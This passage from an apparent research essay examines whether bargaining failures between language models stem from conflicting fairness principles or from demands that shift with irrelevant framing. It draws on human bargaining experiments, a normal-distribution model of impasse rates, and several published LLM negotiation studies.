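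If each player claims the share given by the norm that favours them, the claims add up to 130 tickets. If the prizes were equal, both norms would give the same split and the claims wouldn't conflict. According to the lecture notes, between 8 and 33% of the lottery bargains failed, most often when both players knew enough to apply more than one norm, or when it wasn't public what each of them knew. But rival norms don't always lead to an impasse. In Roth and Malouf's chip experiment, only 7 of the 184 games ended without agreement, perhaps because players had twelve minutes to exchange messages and proposals.

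This disagreement could be principled. Stating the prizes in cents wouldn't remove it, because equal tickets and equal money would still be different splits. But some evidence suggests that players favoured whichever norm suited them. The outcome depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. When only the $20 player knew them, that player usually kept quiet and the pair usually split the tickets equally, although many $5 players suspected they were being treated unfairly. A $20 player who believed in equal money should have told the other player about the prizes. Each player kept the same prize from one opponent to the next, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have changed norms with the other prize.

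### The same norm with different expectations

Roth and Schoumaker suspected that information about the prizes worked by changing what each player expected the other to accept. To test this, they varied the players' expectations while keeping the prizes ($40 and $10), the rules and the information the same. Each player played 25 games. In two of the three groups, the first 15 games were secretly against a computer program. One group's program pushed for an equal split of the tickets, and the other's pushed for 20 to 80, which equalises expected winnings. In the last ten games, players met real people from their own group and could see how they had recently played. These are the average agreements in those ten games:

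| Earlier experience | Tickets for the $40 player | Tickets for the $10 player |
|---|---|---|
| Program pushing for 20–80 | 27.3% | 69.5% |
| Real opponents throughout | 43.2% | 55.7% |
| Program pushing for 50–50 | 49.7% | 50.2% |

The differences showed no significant trend over the ten games. Anyone who inferred fairness norms from these agreements alone would have concluded that the groups held different norms, although they differed mainly in what they had learned to expect.

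The rules of the game show how this can happen. Both players state a demand, and if the demands are incompatible, each either repeats their own or accepts what the other has offered. A player who demands p, and whose opponent demands p′, gets 1 − p′ by accepting. Repeating the demand yields p if the opponent gives way and nothing otherwise. If q is the probability that the opponent will repeat too, then repeating is better when

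(1 − q)p > 1 − p′, or equivalently q < (p + p′ − 1)/p.

Suppose the $40 player demands 50% and the $10 player demands 80%. The threshold for the $40 player is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If this player thinks the other has a 50% chance of standing firm, it pays to insist on half. At 70% it pays to take the 20%, even if the player still considers half to be fair. (Fifteen games with the same outcome may also have changed what players thought was fair, and the design can't separate the two effects.)

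Expectations also seem to explain a framing effect on cooperation. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students and Israeli trainee pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". Players cooperated more when it was called the Community Game. The name affected their choices far more than people predicting those choices had expected, and players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate.

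The name seems to change mainly what players believe about each other, rather than what they value. As Capraro and Vanzo report, Ellingsen and colleagues later found that such effects vanish when the players move one after the other. The second player then knows what the first has done and doesn't have to guess.

The same can happen with offers. In *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, buyers who valued a good highly offered less for it when sellers couldn't see how much the buyers valued it. They also reported expecting these sellers to accept. The sellers' ignorance gave the buyers no new reason to think that a lower price was fair.

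Even a cue that has nothing to do with fairness can help bargainers coordinate when each has to guess what the other will demand. Isoni and colleagues distinguish focal points based on payoffs, such as an equal split, from those based on incidental labels. Following a label makes sense if the other side is likely to follow it too. A model that does this isn't necessarily confused, but its demand isn't good evidence of what it considers fair.

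The dictator game largely removes this explanation, because the recipient has no decision for the dictator to predict.

### A bias towards one's own side

People's views of fairness also shift with the side they are on. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe an experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked 7 hours for $25 and another had worked 10 hours. Participants who imagined they had worked 10 hours thought they should get $35.24 on average. When the other person had worked 10 hours, participants thought $30.29 was fair. Pay in proportion to hours would be $35.71, so participants favored almost proportional pay for themselves but about halfway between proportional and equal pay for someone else.

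Babcock and colleagues' own experiment connects this bias to impasse. They gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a traffic accident and randomly assigned each to be the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle and paid legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If a pair failed to settle, the outcome was the ruling of a judge who had read the same pages and awarded $30,560. Before bargaining, the students guessed the ruling, with a reward for accuracy. The plaintiff's guess was higher than the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't.

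Half of the pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Only 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and the average gap between their guesses was about $4,700 instead of $21,800. The exercise gave them no new facts or principles, so it's hard to see why it would have prevented nearly all the impasses if those had come from a clash of principles. In earlier work by the same research group, telling people about the bias made no difference, apparently because they expected it only in their opponents.

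Other studies measured judgements of fairness directly, which are not quite the same as guesses about a judge's decision. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side, and that the size of this bias strongly predicted how long costly strikes lasted in their bargaining task. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review further experiments and a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where the bias affected real strikes. They attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence.

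The bias is systematic, since plaintiffs and defendants as groups lean in opposite directions. But it isn't principled, because students were assigned their roles at random and nothing about the accident depends on those roles.

Some studies find no such bias. Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) note in *The pernicious role of asymmetric history in negotiations* that Gächter and Riedl found no sign that bargainers endorsed fairness ideals opportunistically. Another study found that dictators didn't generally adopt the view of fairness that benefited them most.

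Dezső and colleagues' own experiments show how a principle and a bias can produce the same demand. Pairs of people answered trivia questions and pooled their earnings. In some pairs, one partner then received everything. Pairs with this unequal history later reached agreement over new earnings less often, but only if the same two people met again. The researchers conclude that losers wanted compensation only from the person who had won at their expense. A principle of compensation would direct the demand at that same person, so the demand may be principled. But it would be evidence of a principle only if the same people also offered compensation when they had won.

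A seat swap, in which the same party judges a bargain from both sides, directly tests whether a norm that varies with context is still a principle. This is easier to do with models than with people because a copy of a model can answer from the second side with no memory of the first answer. DeepSeek would probably fail one such test, since it advised people to offer other AIs a smaller share than it would accept itself in their place.

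The four explanations predict different results when an evaluator changes the test:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Chance | The shift shrinks or changes direction as answers accumulate |
| A context-dependent rule | The shift follows the relevant fact through different wordings, and also appears when the model judges as an outsider |
| Different expectations | The shift disappears when the model decides alone or already knows the other side's claim |
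| A bias towards its own side | The shift reverses when the model changes seats and the facts stay the same |

A single shift can have more than one cause, so removing the need to guess might shrink it without eliminating it.

### A working criterion

When a model's fairness judgment shifts because of a change that is irrelevant under a norm, the shift is evidence that the model isn't following that norm. The shift may be an application of the norm if the change affects someone's need, contribution, entitlement or relationship to the other party.

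Let r(x) be the facts in prompt x that the norm uses. If two prompts x and y have r(x) = r(y), the norm requires the same split in both. If those facts differ, the split can differ too, but only as the norm implies. Under a proportional norm, for example, r(x) consists of the two contributions. If A contributed $25 and B $75, A's share is 25%. Listing B first should not change that share. Doubling A's contribution should raise it to 50/125, or 40%. A model that lowered A's share instead wouldn't be following the norm, even though it was responding to a relevant fact.

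Whether a shift in the split is principled depends on the norm. In Roth and Malouf's chip experiment, bargainers need to know what the chips are worth to apply an equal-money norm, but not to apply an equal-chips norm. If they move from 50–50 to 75–25 after learning the values, they may be applying the equal-money norm, but the move is evidence against the equal-chips norm.

This leaves a loophole, because any behaviour fits some rule. For example, a model could perfectly follow the rule "Claim 60% if the unit is BTC and 50% if it is Bitcoin." An evaluator should therefore name the norm and the facts it depends on before seeing the results, and require the norm to treat both seats alike.

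A norm that varies with context may still be a principle. Real norms can be complicated, and a shift that looks arbitrary may follow from a fact the evaluator overlooked. If a simple rule predicts a model's splits in new situations, as moral ratings predicted dictator-game choices in Capraro and Vanzo's study, that is some evidence that the norm is a principle. It isn't sufficient, because the rule may still depend on a cue that gives neither party a reason to accept a different split.

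For ambiguous words such as "steal", the evaluator can state the disputed fact in every version, for instance that neither party owned the money beforehand. If the shift persists, the model is probably responding to the word rather than to an inference about ownership.

### Applying it to four changes

Changing $10 to 1,000 cents alters none of the relevant facts, so if the model's answers reliably shift, that counts against the claim that it follows a norm based on those facts. The amount has to stay the same, because going from $10 to 10 cents would also change the stake. The evaluator should also allow for rounding, since two people can split 500 cents equally but can't split $5 equally in whole dollars.

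Changing dollars to rice may change how much each party needs the good, and a norm based on need could justify giving more to a hungrier party. But if the prompt describes both parties identically, an impartial norm gives no reason to favour either of them. If each extra kilogram is also worth less than the one before, an equal split gives the greatest total benefit. Moving from 50–50 to 70–30 is therefore hard to justify unless the prompt implies that one party needs the rice more. When a model plays for itself, giving all the rice to a person would be sensible because the model can't eat it, but the same reasoning applies to dollars, which the model can't spend.

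Changing a gift to a trade usually changes both what people are entitled to and their relationship. The Llama 4 models may therefore be applying an ordinary norm about property when they refuse to offer a discount in the currency trading story. If so, they should also accept the market price as buyers. A model that refuses to give a discount as the seller but demands one as the buyer is more likely to be favouring its own side.

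Changing $10 to $10,000 doesn't by itself alter anyone's contribution or entitlement, so norms of equal or proportional division should give the same shares. A norm based on need can give different ones. Suppose one party needs $8 for medicine, and the norm is to cover this first and split the rest equally. If the total is S, that party's share is

(8 + (S − 8)/2)/S = ½ + 4/S,

which is 90% of $10 but only 50.04% of $10,000. The norm hasn't changed, although the percentage has changed a lot. But it applies only if the prompt mentions such a need, and it implies a share that falls steadily towards one half. It can't justify shares that fall and then rise again, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did in the dictator game.

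## How many impasses can unstable norms produce on their own?

When two models' demands shift for reasons that no fairness norm can justify, the models may fail to agree even if their demands average out to the same split over many prompts. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how often this happens. If the average demands are compatible and the shifts spread evenly above and below those averages, instability can make at most half of all bargains fail. The impasse rates in this section are illustrations, calculated from assumed averages and spreads.

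### A model of demands

Let D be the share of the total, in percent, that a model demands in one answer under one frame:

D = μ + F + G + ε

- μ is the model's average demand over all frames, which stands in for its norm.
- F is the frame main effect, the shift that the frame produces in all models alike.
- G is the model-by-frame interaction, the extra shift that the frame produces in this model.
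- ε is sampling noise, the variation between answers to the same prompt.

For example, a model might claim 50% on average. A prompt that names $10,000 raises every model's claim by 4 points and this model's by another 3, and this answer happens to be 2 points low, so the model claims 55%.

In the Nash demand game, an impasse occurs when the two demands add up to more than 100. If the demands are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, their sum is also normal, and

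P(impasse) = 1 − Φ((100 − μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose both models claim 48% on average with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their average claims leave 4 points to spare, and the sum has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. Since 4/7.1 is about 0.57, the probability of an impasse is 1 − Φ(0.57), or 29%.

| Standard deviation of each demand | Average claims of 48% and 48% | Average claims of 55% and 50% |
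|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8% fail | 96% fail |
| 5 points | 29% | 76% |
| 10 points | 39% | 64% |
| 20 points | 44% | 57% |

The models in the middle column agree on average, so all their impasses come from instability. In the right-hand column, the average claims exceed the total by 5 points, and more noise means fewer impasses because the claims sometimes happen to fit within the total. Noise therefore makes real disagreement harder to detect. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the impasse rates in the two columns differ by 88 percentage points, but with a standard deviation of 10 points, they differ by only 25. An evaluator who ran 20 bargains for each pair at the higher noise level would expect about 8 failures from one pair and 13 from the other, which is too small a difference to be reliable.

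The formula depends on the sum of the average claims, not the difference between them. Two models that claim 58% and 38% on average reach an impasse as often as two that both claim 48%. Similarly, two models that both claim 52.5% reach an impasse as often as the pair at 55% and 50%.

The ultimatum offers that Araujo and Uhlig collected suggest that standard deviations of 5 or 10 points are realistic. Their standard errors and sample sizes imply a standard deviation in offers, over all amounts and pairings, of 12 points for GPT-5 mini and up to about 45 for the larger Llama. After their regression accounts for the amount and the pairing, the remaining standard deviation is about 5 points for DeepSeek, 8 for Gemma, 9 for the smaller Llama, 10 for GPT-5 mini, 17 for the larger Llama and 20 for Mistral. These figures are upper estimates of the sampling noise, because some of the remaining variation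 may come from fitting straight lines to curved responses. A proposer demands whatever it doesn't offer, so demands have the same spread as offers.

### Leaving room for error

Bargainers who know that demands are noisy can protect themselves by claiming less. *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors* analyses a game in which the parties or their intermediaries make mistakes when reporting bids. The game has only one equilibrium with trade. As the errors shrink, this equilibrium approaches the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

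The normal model shows how much room is worth leaving. Suppose both players know that their demands have a standard deviation of σ, and each chooses the target that maximises its own average payoff. In the symmetric equilibrium, z solves

Φ(z)/φ(z) = 50/(σ√2),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and each player aims for 50 − zσ/√2. With σ = 5, both aim for about 45% and 7% of bargains fail. With σ = 10, both aim for about 43% and 16% fail. Aiming for 48% instead would lead to 29% and 39% failures.

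The Anthropic models that Affonso tested demanded 32 to 41%, which leaves even more room for claims to vary without causing an impasse. If two players each claimed 41% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would fail to agree only about 10% of the time. A low demand may therefore reflect caution about what the other side will claim rather than a belief that the other side deserves more. Affonso's players also saw the full history of earlier rounds, so they could have learned what their opponent would claim.

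### Claims that cluster on 50

A normal distribution poorly describes a model that nearly always claims half, as DeepSeek and Claude did in Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games. If two models' claims follow normal distributions centred on exactly 50, their sum exceeds 100 half the time, so half of all bargains fail, however small the noise. But two models that each claim exactly 50 agree, because their claims add up to 100.

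Suppose instead that each model claims 50 with probability 0.8, and 40 or 60 with probability 0.1 each. The bargain fails if one model claims 60 while the other claims 50, or if both claim 60:

2 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1² = 0.17.

So 17% of bargains fail, although each model claims an equal split four times out of five. If each model claims 60 with probability q and 40 with the same probability, the failure rate is 2q − 3q². The rate falls to about 9% when q is 5%, and to about 4% when q is 2%.

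It also matters whether models depart from the norm by claiming more or less. Two models that each claim 50 with probability 0.8 and otherwise claim 40 always agree. If they otherwise claim 60, they fail to agree 36% of the time, even though the standard deviation of their claims is the same. Most of the departures in Einwiller and colleagues' games were generous, which in a demand game would leave money unclaimed instead of causing impasses. Qwen was the main exception and would be more likely to cause impasses.

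Lopsided distributions can also push the failure rate above the one-half limit. If two models each claim 51 in 90% of bargains and 41 in the rest, their average claim is 50, but 81% of their bargains fail.

### Shifts that two models share

The calculations so far treat the two demands as independent. In a real bargain, both agents usually see the same total and the same currency, and a frame that makes one of them claim more may do the same to the other. If both agents face the same frame, the sum of their demands is

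μ₁ + μ₂ + 2F + G₁ + G₂ + ε₁ + ε₂.

The frame main effect, F, enters the sum of the two demands twice. If the other terms are independent and have the same variances in both models, the variance of the sum is 4σ_F² + 2σ_G² + 2σ_ε², so a shared shift adds twice as much variance as separate shifts of the same size. F cancels out of the difference between the two demands, which means it can cause impasses even between models that always claim the same amount as each other.

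Take two models that each claim 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The failure rate depends on how their shifts are related:

| How the demands move | Standard deviation of the sum | Bargains that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 7.1 | 8% |
| Always together | 10 | 16% |
| Always in opposite directions | 0 | 0% |

When the models' demands move by equal amounts in opposite directions, their sum stays at 90 and the bargain always succeeds, even though each model on its own looks as unstable as before.

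Shared shifts also concentrate impasses in particular frames. Suppose two models each claim 48% on average, with sampling noise that has a standard deviation of 2 points. Half of the frames raise both claims by 5 points, and the other half lower both by 5. Then 98% of bargains fail in the first half of the frames, and practically none fail in the second. The overall failure rate is 49%, but an evaluator who tested a single frame would report either near-certain failure or near-certain success.

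Two agents may also have different frames, since each has its own role and system prompt. Their shifts can still add up, even when the roles are opposites. If the word "seller" leads one model to ask for more and "buyer" leads the other to concede less, both demands rise.

### A ranking that reverses with the stake

Two of Araujo and Uhlig's models show what happens when shifts cancel. They fitted a straight line to each model's ultimatum offers over the four amounts, pooling all the pairings of humans and AIs. With x = log₁₀(amount in dollars) − 1, which is 0 at $10 and 3 at $10,000, the fitted offers in percent are

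DeepSeek: 40.52 − 5.12x
Gemma: 14.62 + 5.72x.

DeepSeek offers 26 points more than Gemma at $10 but 7 points less at $10,000. The lines cross where 25.90 = 10.84x, with x being the number of tenfold increases from $10, so x is about 2.39 and the amount is about $2,450. This crossing point is an interpolation, because the experiment used no amounts between $1,000 and $10,000. An evaluator would therefore call DeepSeek the more generous model after testing only $10, but Gemma after testing only $10,000.

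For this pair, the effect of the stake is almost entirely an interaction, since the two slopes average only 0.3 points per tenfold increase. The shares the two models keep add up to about 145% of the total at $10 and 143% at $10,000. If they claimed these shares in a demand game, they would fail to agree at either stake, and the only change would be which model demanded more.

The amount explains 9% of the variation in DeepSeek's offers and 7% in Gemma's, so the reversal doesn't reliably predict which model's offer is higher in any single pair. If the offers were normally distributed around the fitted lines, a random DeepSeek offer would be higher than a random Gemma offer about 80% of the time at $10 and about 41% of the time at $10,000.

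Pooling is a more serious problem. These are the fitted offers at the lowest and highest stakes in each pairing, with slightly negative values shown as zero:

| Pairing | DeepSeek, $10 → $10,000 | Gemma, $10 → $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| For itself, against an AI | 54% → 6% | 50% → 5% |
| For itself, against a human | 50% → 50% | 11% → 29% |
| Advising a human, against an AI | 10% → 10% | 0% → 86% |
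| Advising a human, against a human | 49% → 46% | 0% → 7% |

DeepSeek offers more than Gemma at low stakes and less at high stakes in only one pairing, where the models advise a human who is making an offer to an AI. In the other three pairings, DeepSeek offers more at both low and high stakes.

The first row shows a nearly pure main effect of frame. Both models' offers fall sharply together, so their ranking doesn't change, but the shares they keep add up to 96% at $10 and 189% at $10,000. If the models claimed these shares in a demand game, they would reach agreement at $10 and an impasse at $10,000, despite remaining almost identical to each other.

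Ultimatum offers also reflect strategy. Araujo and Uhlig, for example, attribute the most generous offers to fear of rejection. DeepSeek and Gemma could therefore have the same fairness norm and differ only in how they predict responders will react as the sum grows. The coefficients show a reversal in the models' offers, but not necessarily in their fairness norms.

Rankings also change when pairings aren't pooled and no straight line is fitted. In the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, four of the ten models offered a larger share than the human players at some stakes and a smaller share at others.

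Large reversals may be less common in the chatbots that most people use. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu repeated Araujo and Uhlig's experiment on five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, collecting 6,832 offers. All five proposed shares between 30 and 47%, without the extremes of the original study. If average offers stay in that range at each stake and in each pairing, any two of these models can differ by at most 17 points. Smaller reversals are still possible, and even a few points matter when two claims add up to nearly 100.

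### Self-play as a baseline

Self-play seems like a natural way to measure how many impasses unstable norms cause. Two copies of a model have the same principles, so any impasse between them should come from something other than a disagreement over principles. Any additional impasses in cross-play, where different models bargain with each other, should come from that disagreement.

But a model that always claims 55% fails against itself every time, and agrees every time with a model that always claims 45%. The second model also always agrees with itself. Subtracting self-play failures from cross-play failures would correctly show that the first model reaches fewer impasses with a model that has a different norm than with a copy of itself, but the difference doesn't measure whether the two models share a principle.

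This problem applies to symmetric demand games in general. If two models have independent noise with the same standard deviation, z in the impasse formula for cross-play is the average of their two self-play values. The cross-play failure rate therefore lies between the two self-play rates, however far apart the models' norms are. For example, suppose one model claims 60% on average and another claims 40%, both with a standard deviation of 5 points. The first fails 99.8% of the time against itself, the second fails 0.2% of the time against itself, and they fail 50% of the time against each other.

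Self-play is more useful when the two sides have contributed different amounts. In the earlier example with contributions of $25 and $75, copies always agree, while a mixed pair claims a total of $125 in one seating and $75 in the other. These totals average $100, the same as in self-play, but the first seating ends in an impasse. An evaluator needs separate results for each seating, because averaging the claims would hide the impasse.

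Self-play can also exaggerate the effect of frames. Copies of a model share both the frame main effect and the model's own reaction to the frame (the interaction), so the interaction contributes 4σ_G² to the variance of the sum, compared with 2σ_G² in cross-play. Suppose every model claims 45% on average, the interaction has a standard deviation of 5 points, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, and there is no main effect. Then 17% of bargains fail in self-play, compared with 9% in cross-play. Using self-play as the baseline would overstate how many cross-play impasses come from instability.

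*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. The researchers tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on six simple games. Most of the games are about cooperation or coordination, but 141 scenarios have the same structure as the earlier choice between Bach and Stravinsky (the "battle of the sexes" game), where there is nothing to divide. The prompts contained no information about the opponent, so the researchers could calculate cross-play results by pairing answers from the self-play runs.

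Across all the games, the models reached the best joint outcome less often in cross-play (57%) than in self-play (63%). In the battle of the sexes, though, cross-play improved coordination by 6 points on average. GPT-5.2 gained 22 points and GPT-5 Nano 21, while Claude 4.5 Opus and Sonnet lost 9 and 10. Cobben and colleagues say coordination improved because copies of a model tend to insist on their own preferred option in the same way, and mixing models breaks this symmetry.

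Some arithmetic supports the explanation. If each copy independently chooses its own preferred option with probability p, they coordinate with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. GPT-5 Nano coordinated with itself only 23% of the time, which matches a p of about 87%. Claude Opus coordinated with itself 68% of the time, which is above the 50% limit, so its copies must have broken the tie with some cue, such as the order of the options or the copies' seats. A different model may not use the same cue, which would explain why Opus did worse in cross-play.

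Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found that seats mattered. They had four models play in all 12 ordered pairings. In a coordination game with an option called "Opera", the outcome that players settled on depended on the seat rather than the model. "Opera" was also the first option listed, so a preference for the first label could equally be the cause.

In repeated games, a partner's behaviour can change what a model does, which self-play can't reveal. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves but started defecting against the smallest model, which usually defected. This experiment tested cooperation, but if a similar effect occurs in bargaining, a model's demands against a copy would poorly predict its demands against a tougher opponent, even if its view of fairness stays the same.

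A model may also play differently if it knows that it faces a copy. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested 13 models on one-shot games without communication and told each model that the other players were running the same model. Two models consistently did better in two-player games than the standard equilibrium for uncoordinated players. In a demand game, a model told this could reason that its copy will make the same claim, and settle on 50. Self-play would then produce fewer impasses than cross-play, even if the models in cross-play had identical norms, because only the self-play prompt lets a model predict the other side's claim.

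## What has caused the impasses seen in experiments so far?

The arithmetic shows only that unstable demands could cause many impasses. To tell whether impasses come from instability or from rival principles, an experimenter would have to let different models bargain, change the description without changing the facts, and record every failure to agree. The clearest impasses over principle are still those between Stastny and colleagues' trained agents, whose principles the researchers chose. In the experiments with language models, impasses more often seem to happen simply because a model makes an offer the other side has good reason to refuse.

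### Average demands that fit together

Affonso's Nash demand game is the largest test of what different models claim from each other. Two players claim shares of 100 tokens in each of ten rounds. Sixteen of the 25 models, mostly the cheaper ones, played every other model and themselves, with five games per pair. Their average demands against other models ranged from 32 to 51%, so two averages can add up to more than 100% only if both are above 49%. In all other pairings, any failures must come from rounds in which at least one model claimed more than its average.

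The paper doesn't report how often that happened. It summarises each negotiation by the average demand and the standard deviation of demands within a game. It does give coordination rates of 62 to 85%, but these pool six other games, including one in which a player wins by failing to match the opponent. Affonso has published the round-by-round data, so other researchers could count the failures.

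The timing of the failures would be as informative as their number. Suppose two models play ten rounds. Each claims 60 in the first round, they fail to agree, and each claims 43 from then on. Their claims average just under 45, and they fail once. Two other models each pick 35 or 55 at random each round. Their claims also average 45, but they fail in a quarter of the rounds, whenever both pick 55. The first pair seems to be learning about each other, while the second pair has unstable demands. If two models instead failed round after round, each repeating the same claim, a clash of principles would be a more plausible cause, though two models that repeated their claims without following any principle could produce the same record.

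The low demands of Anthropic's models, 32 to 41%, should be interpreted cautiously. The two small Haiku models bargained with other language models, but the four larger ones played only against fixed strategies, with one game per opponent. None of the nine most capable models in the study played against another language model. A demand made against a program that always does the same thing may reflect how well the model adapts to that program more than what it considers fair.

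Affonso also reports that OpenAI's newest models demand more than Anthropic's, and the models' written reasoning differs in a way that might suggest different norms. Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words, and GPT-5 Nano used it 0.2 times. But these counts cover all 38 games, and a model can also demand less to reduce the risk of a breakdown. Changing the description of the game would help to separate that explanation from a difference in norms. Affonso registered a plan to test cover stories, stated goals and personality prompts, but didn't run those conditions at scale.

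### Compromises that never reached a vote

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, gives the most detailed account of why particular bargains failed. Three representatives, all played by the same model, have instructions to get the best payoff for their own groups. One of them publicly requests one of four plans. Another, the proposer, then picks a single plan for a vote. The plan takes effect if all three vote yes. Otherwise each group gets its fallback payoff. These were the payoffs in one game:

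| Plan | Requesting group | Proposer's group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 58 | 51 | 60 | 3 |
| P4 | 47 | 57 | 50 | 3 |
| P2 | 33 | 77 | 71 | 2 |
| P3 (fallback) | 42 | 41 | 42 | 0 |

The requesting party asked for P1. The proposer put P2 to a vote, the requesting party voted no, and everyone got the fallback. Even a completely selfish proposer would have done better to offer P4, which would have given its group 57 points instead of 41.

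Ali ran 60 games of this kind with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba. In each game, two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, request and reminder that a plan needed three yes votes. One copy also received a count of how many groups would gain from each plan, as in the last column of the table. With these counts, 31 of the 60 games ended in an agreement that benefited everyone, compared with 6 without them.

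In 26 games only the proposer with the counts reached an agreement, and in one game only the proposer without them did. If the counts had no effect, these two numbers should have been about equal, so random variation doesn't explain the difference.

Rival norms don't explain it either. The payoffs were the same in both versions, and the voters never saw the counts. All 37 offers that benefited everyone passed. In 16 of these, the proposer had chosen the compromise better for its own group than the one requested, and the requesting party still voted yes. A party holding out for its own idea of a fair split would have rejected at least some of them. The other 83 offers would have left the requesting group worse off than the fallback, and its representative voted against every one. The voters therefore behaved as self-interested voters would, and the failures came from the proposer's choice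 of offer.

Without the counts, the proposer did much worse than chance. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so picking at random would have put such a plan to the vote about half the time, but the proposer did so only 10% of the time. In all 60 games, the requesting party had asked for a plan that benefited everyone, so the proposer could also have succeeded every time by offering that plan.

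This is the best evidence so far that the description of a bargain can cause impasses. Anyone could work out the counts from the payoffs, so adding them changed nothing relevant to fairness, yet there were 25 fewer impasses in 60 games. But the counts are more like a calculating aid than a change of currency or wording. They may have helped the proposer predict the votes, or the proposer may simply have picked a plan marked with a three. Ali's design can't distinguish these two explanations.

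An earlier experiment with GPT-4.1 had a similar result. Ali played twelve games to a vote, twice each under each voting rule. Each game had eight plans, and only one, the compromise, benefited all three groups. When plans needed unanimous support, 22 of the 24 votes ended in the fallback. The two representatives other than the proposer could make counteroffers before the final vote, but they never suggested the compromise. When a majority was enough, 15 of the 24 votes passed a plan, each time at one group's expense. In a follow-up, Ali told proposers how many groups would gain from each plan and asked them to assume that voters follow their own interests. The number of proposers who chose the compromise rose from one to nine out of twelve, though nobody voted on these offers.

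The experiments can't show how often rival fairness norms cause impasses when models are free to follow them. Ali told every representative to maximise its own group's payoff, which gave them little scope to act on a view about fairness, and one model played all three roles.

### Refusals without any view of fairness

Unlike Ali's proposers, who asked for too much, the language models tested in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tended to ask for too little. In the game, three players trade coloured chips. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another values them at 90 cents, both can gain from a trade. Each player proposes three trades, and the other two decide whether to accept.

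Qian and colleagues compared 216 people, two language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024) and a Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent, a program written for this game, assigns a probability to each set of values the other players might have and updates these probabilities after every response. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

The three kinds of player proposed different trades. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and more of their proposals would have left them worse off. Other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

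A Bayesian agent has no fairness norm. It accepts any trade it can carry out that leaves it better off, so the refusals came from proposers misjudging what the chips were worth to the others. Bargainers can therefore refuse each other often without rival principles or unstable demands. The refusals weren't a sign of a bad overall result either. A refused trade isn't an impasse in this game, because play continues. These are the gains that each kind of group achieved, as a percentage of the most that the players could have gained together without anyone losing:

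| Players | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

The language models accepted most offers but still earned much less than they could have. They often gave away chips early and then couldn't make a better trade that came up later. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that bargaining went well or that the models shared a principle. They might have made generous trades to follow a fairness norm or to avoid a refusal.

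Each group contained only one kind of player, and each group of language models consisted of copies of one model, so different models could not clash. An accommodating model rarely clashes with its copies, but it might do badly against a tougher model.

Qian and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades. An experimenter who counted an invalid proposal as a failed bargain would mistake a lack of competence for a disagreement.

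### Bargaining over $100, $10,000 and $1 million

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) let different models bargain with each other and also varied the amount at stake. Two players take turns proposing how to divide $100, $10,000 or $1 million, and in some games they send a written message with each proposal. In some games, each round of delay also makes the money worth less to one or both players. If they run out of rounds, both get nothing. The current version covers 13 models and more than 80,000 games, including two other types of game about selling products.

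The study measures efficiency instead of reporting how often the players agreed. Suppose they agree in round t that Alice gets the share p, and each round of delay multiplies the value of money by δ_A for Alice and δ_B for Bob. The efficiency of the deal is

δ_A^(t−1) · p + δ_B^(t−1) · (1 − p),

and a breakdown scores zero. This combines failure with delay. If δ is 0.9 for both players and every pair agrees in the second round, the average efficiency is 0.9. It is also 0.9 if nine pairs in ten agree at once and the tenth never agrees.

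Average efficiency puts an upper limit on the share of bargains that broke down. No deal can score more than 1, so the share that ended in agreement must be at least the average efficiency. In the first version of the study, which compared four smaller models, estimated average efficiency ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, depending on the model and its seat. On those estimates, at most 22% of any model's bargains in either seat could have failed, and the true figure is probably lower because delay accounts for some of the loss. The averages varied much more with the model playing Bob (0.78 to 0.97) than with the model playing Alice (0.86 to 0.88). Bob answers the first offer, so the models may have differed more in how readily they accepted offers than in the opening offers they made.

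The fairness measure could mislead anyone looking for shared norms, because two models that never agreed on anything would still get the top score of 1. The score is highest when the players split the money equally, and a breakdown counts as equal because both leave with nothing.

Shapira and colleagues combine the three amounts in their main results, so those results don't show whether bargains over $1 million fail more often than bargains over $100. They also kept the wording of the prompt fixed to save money.

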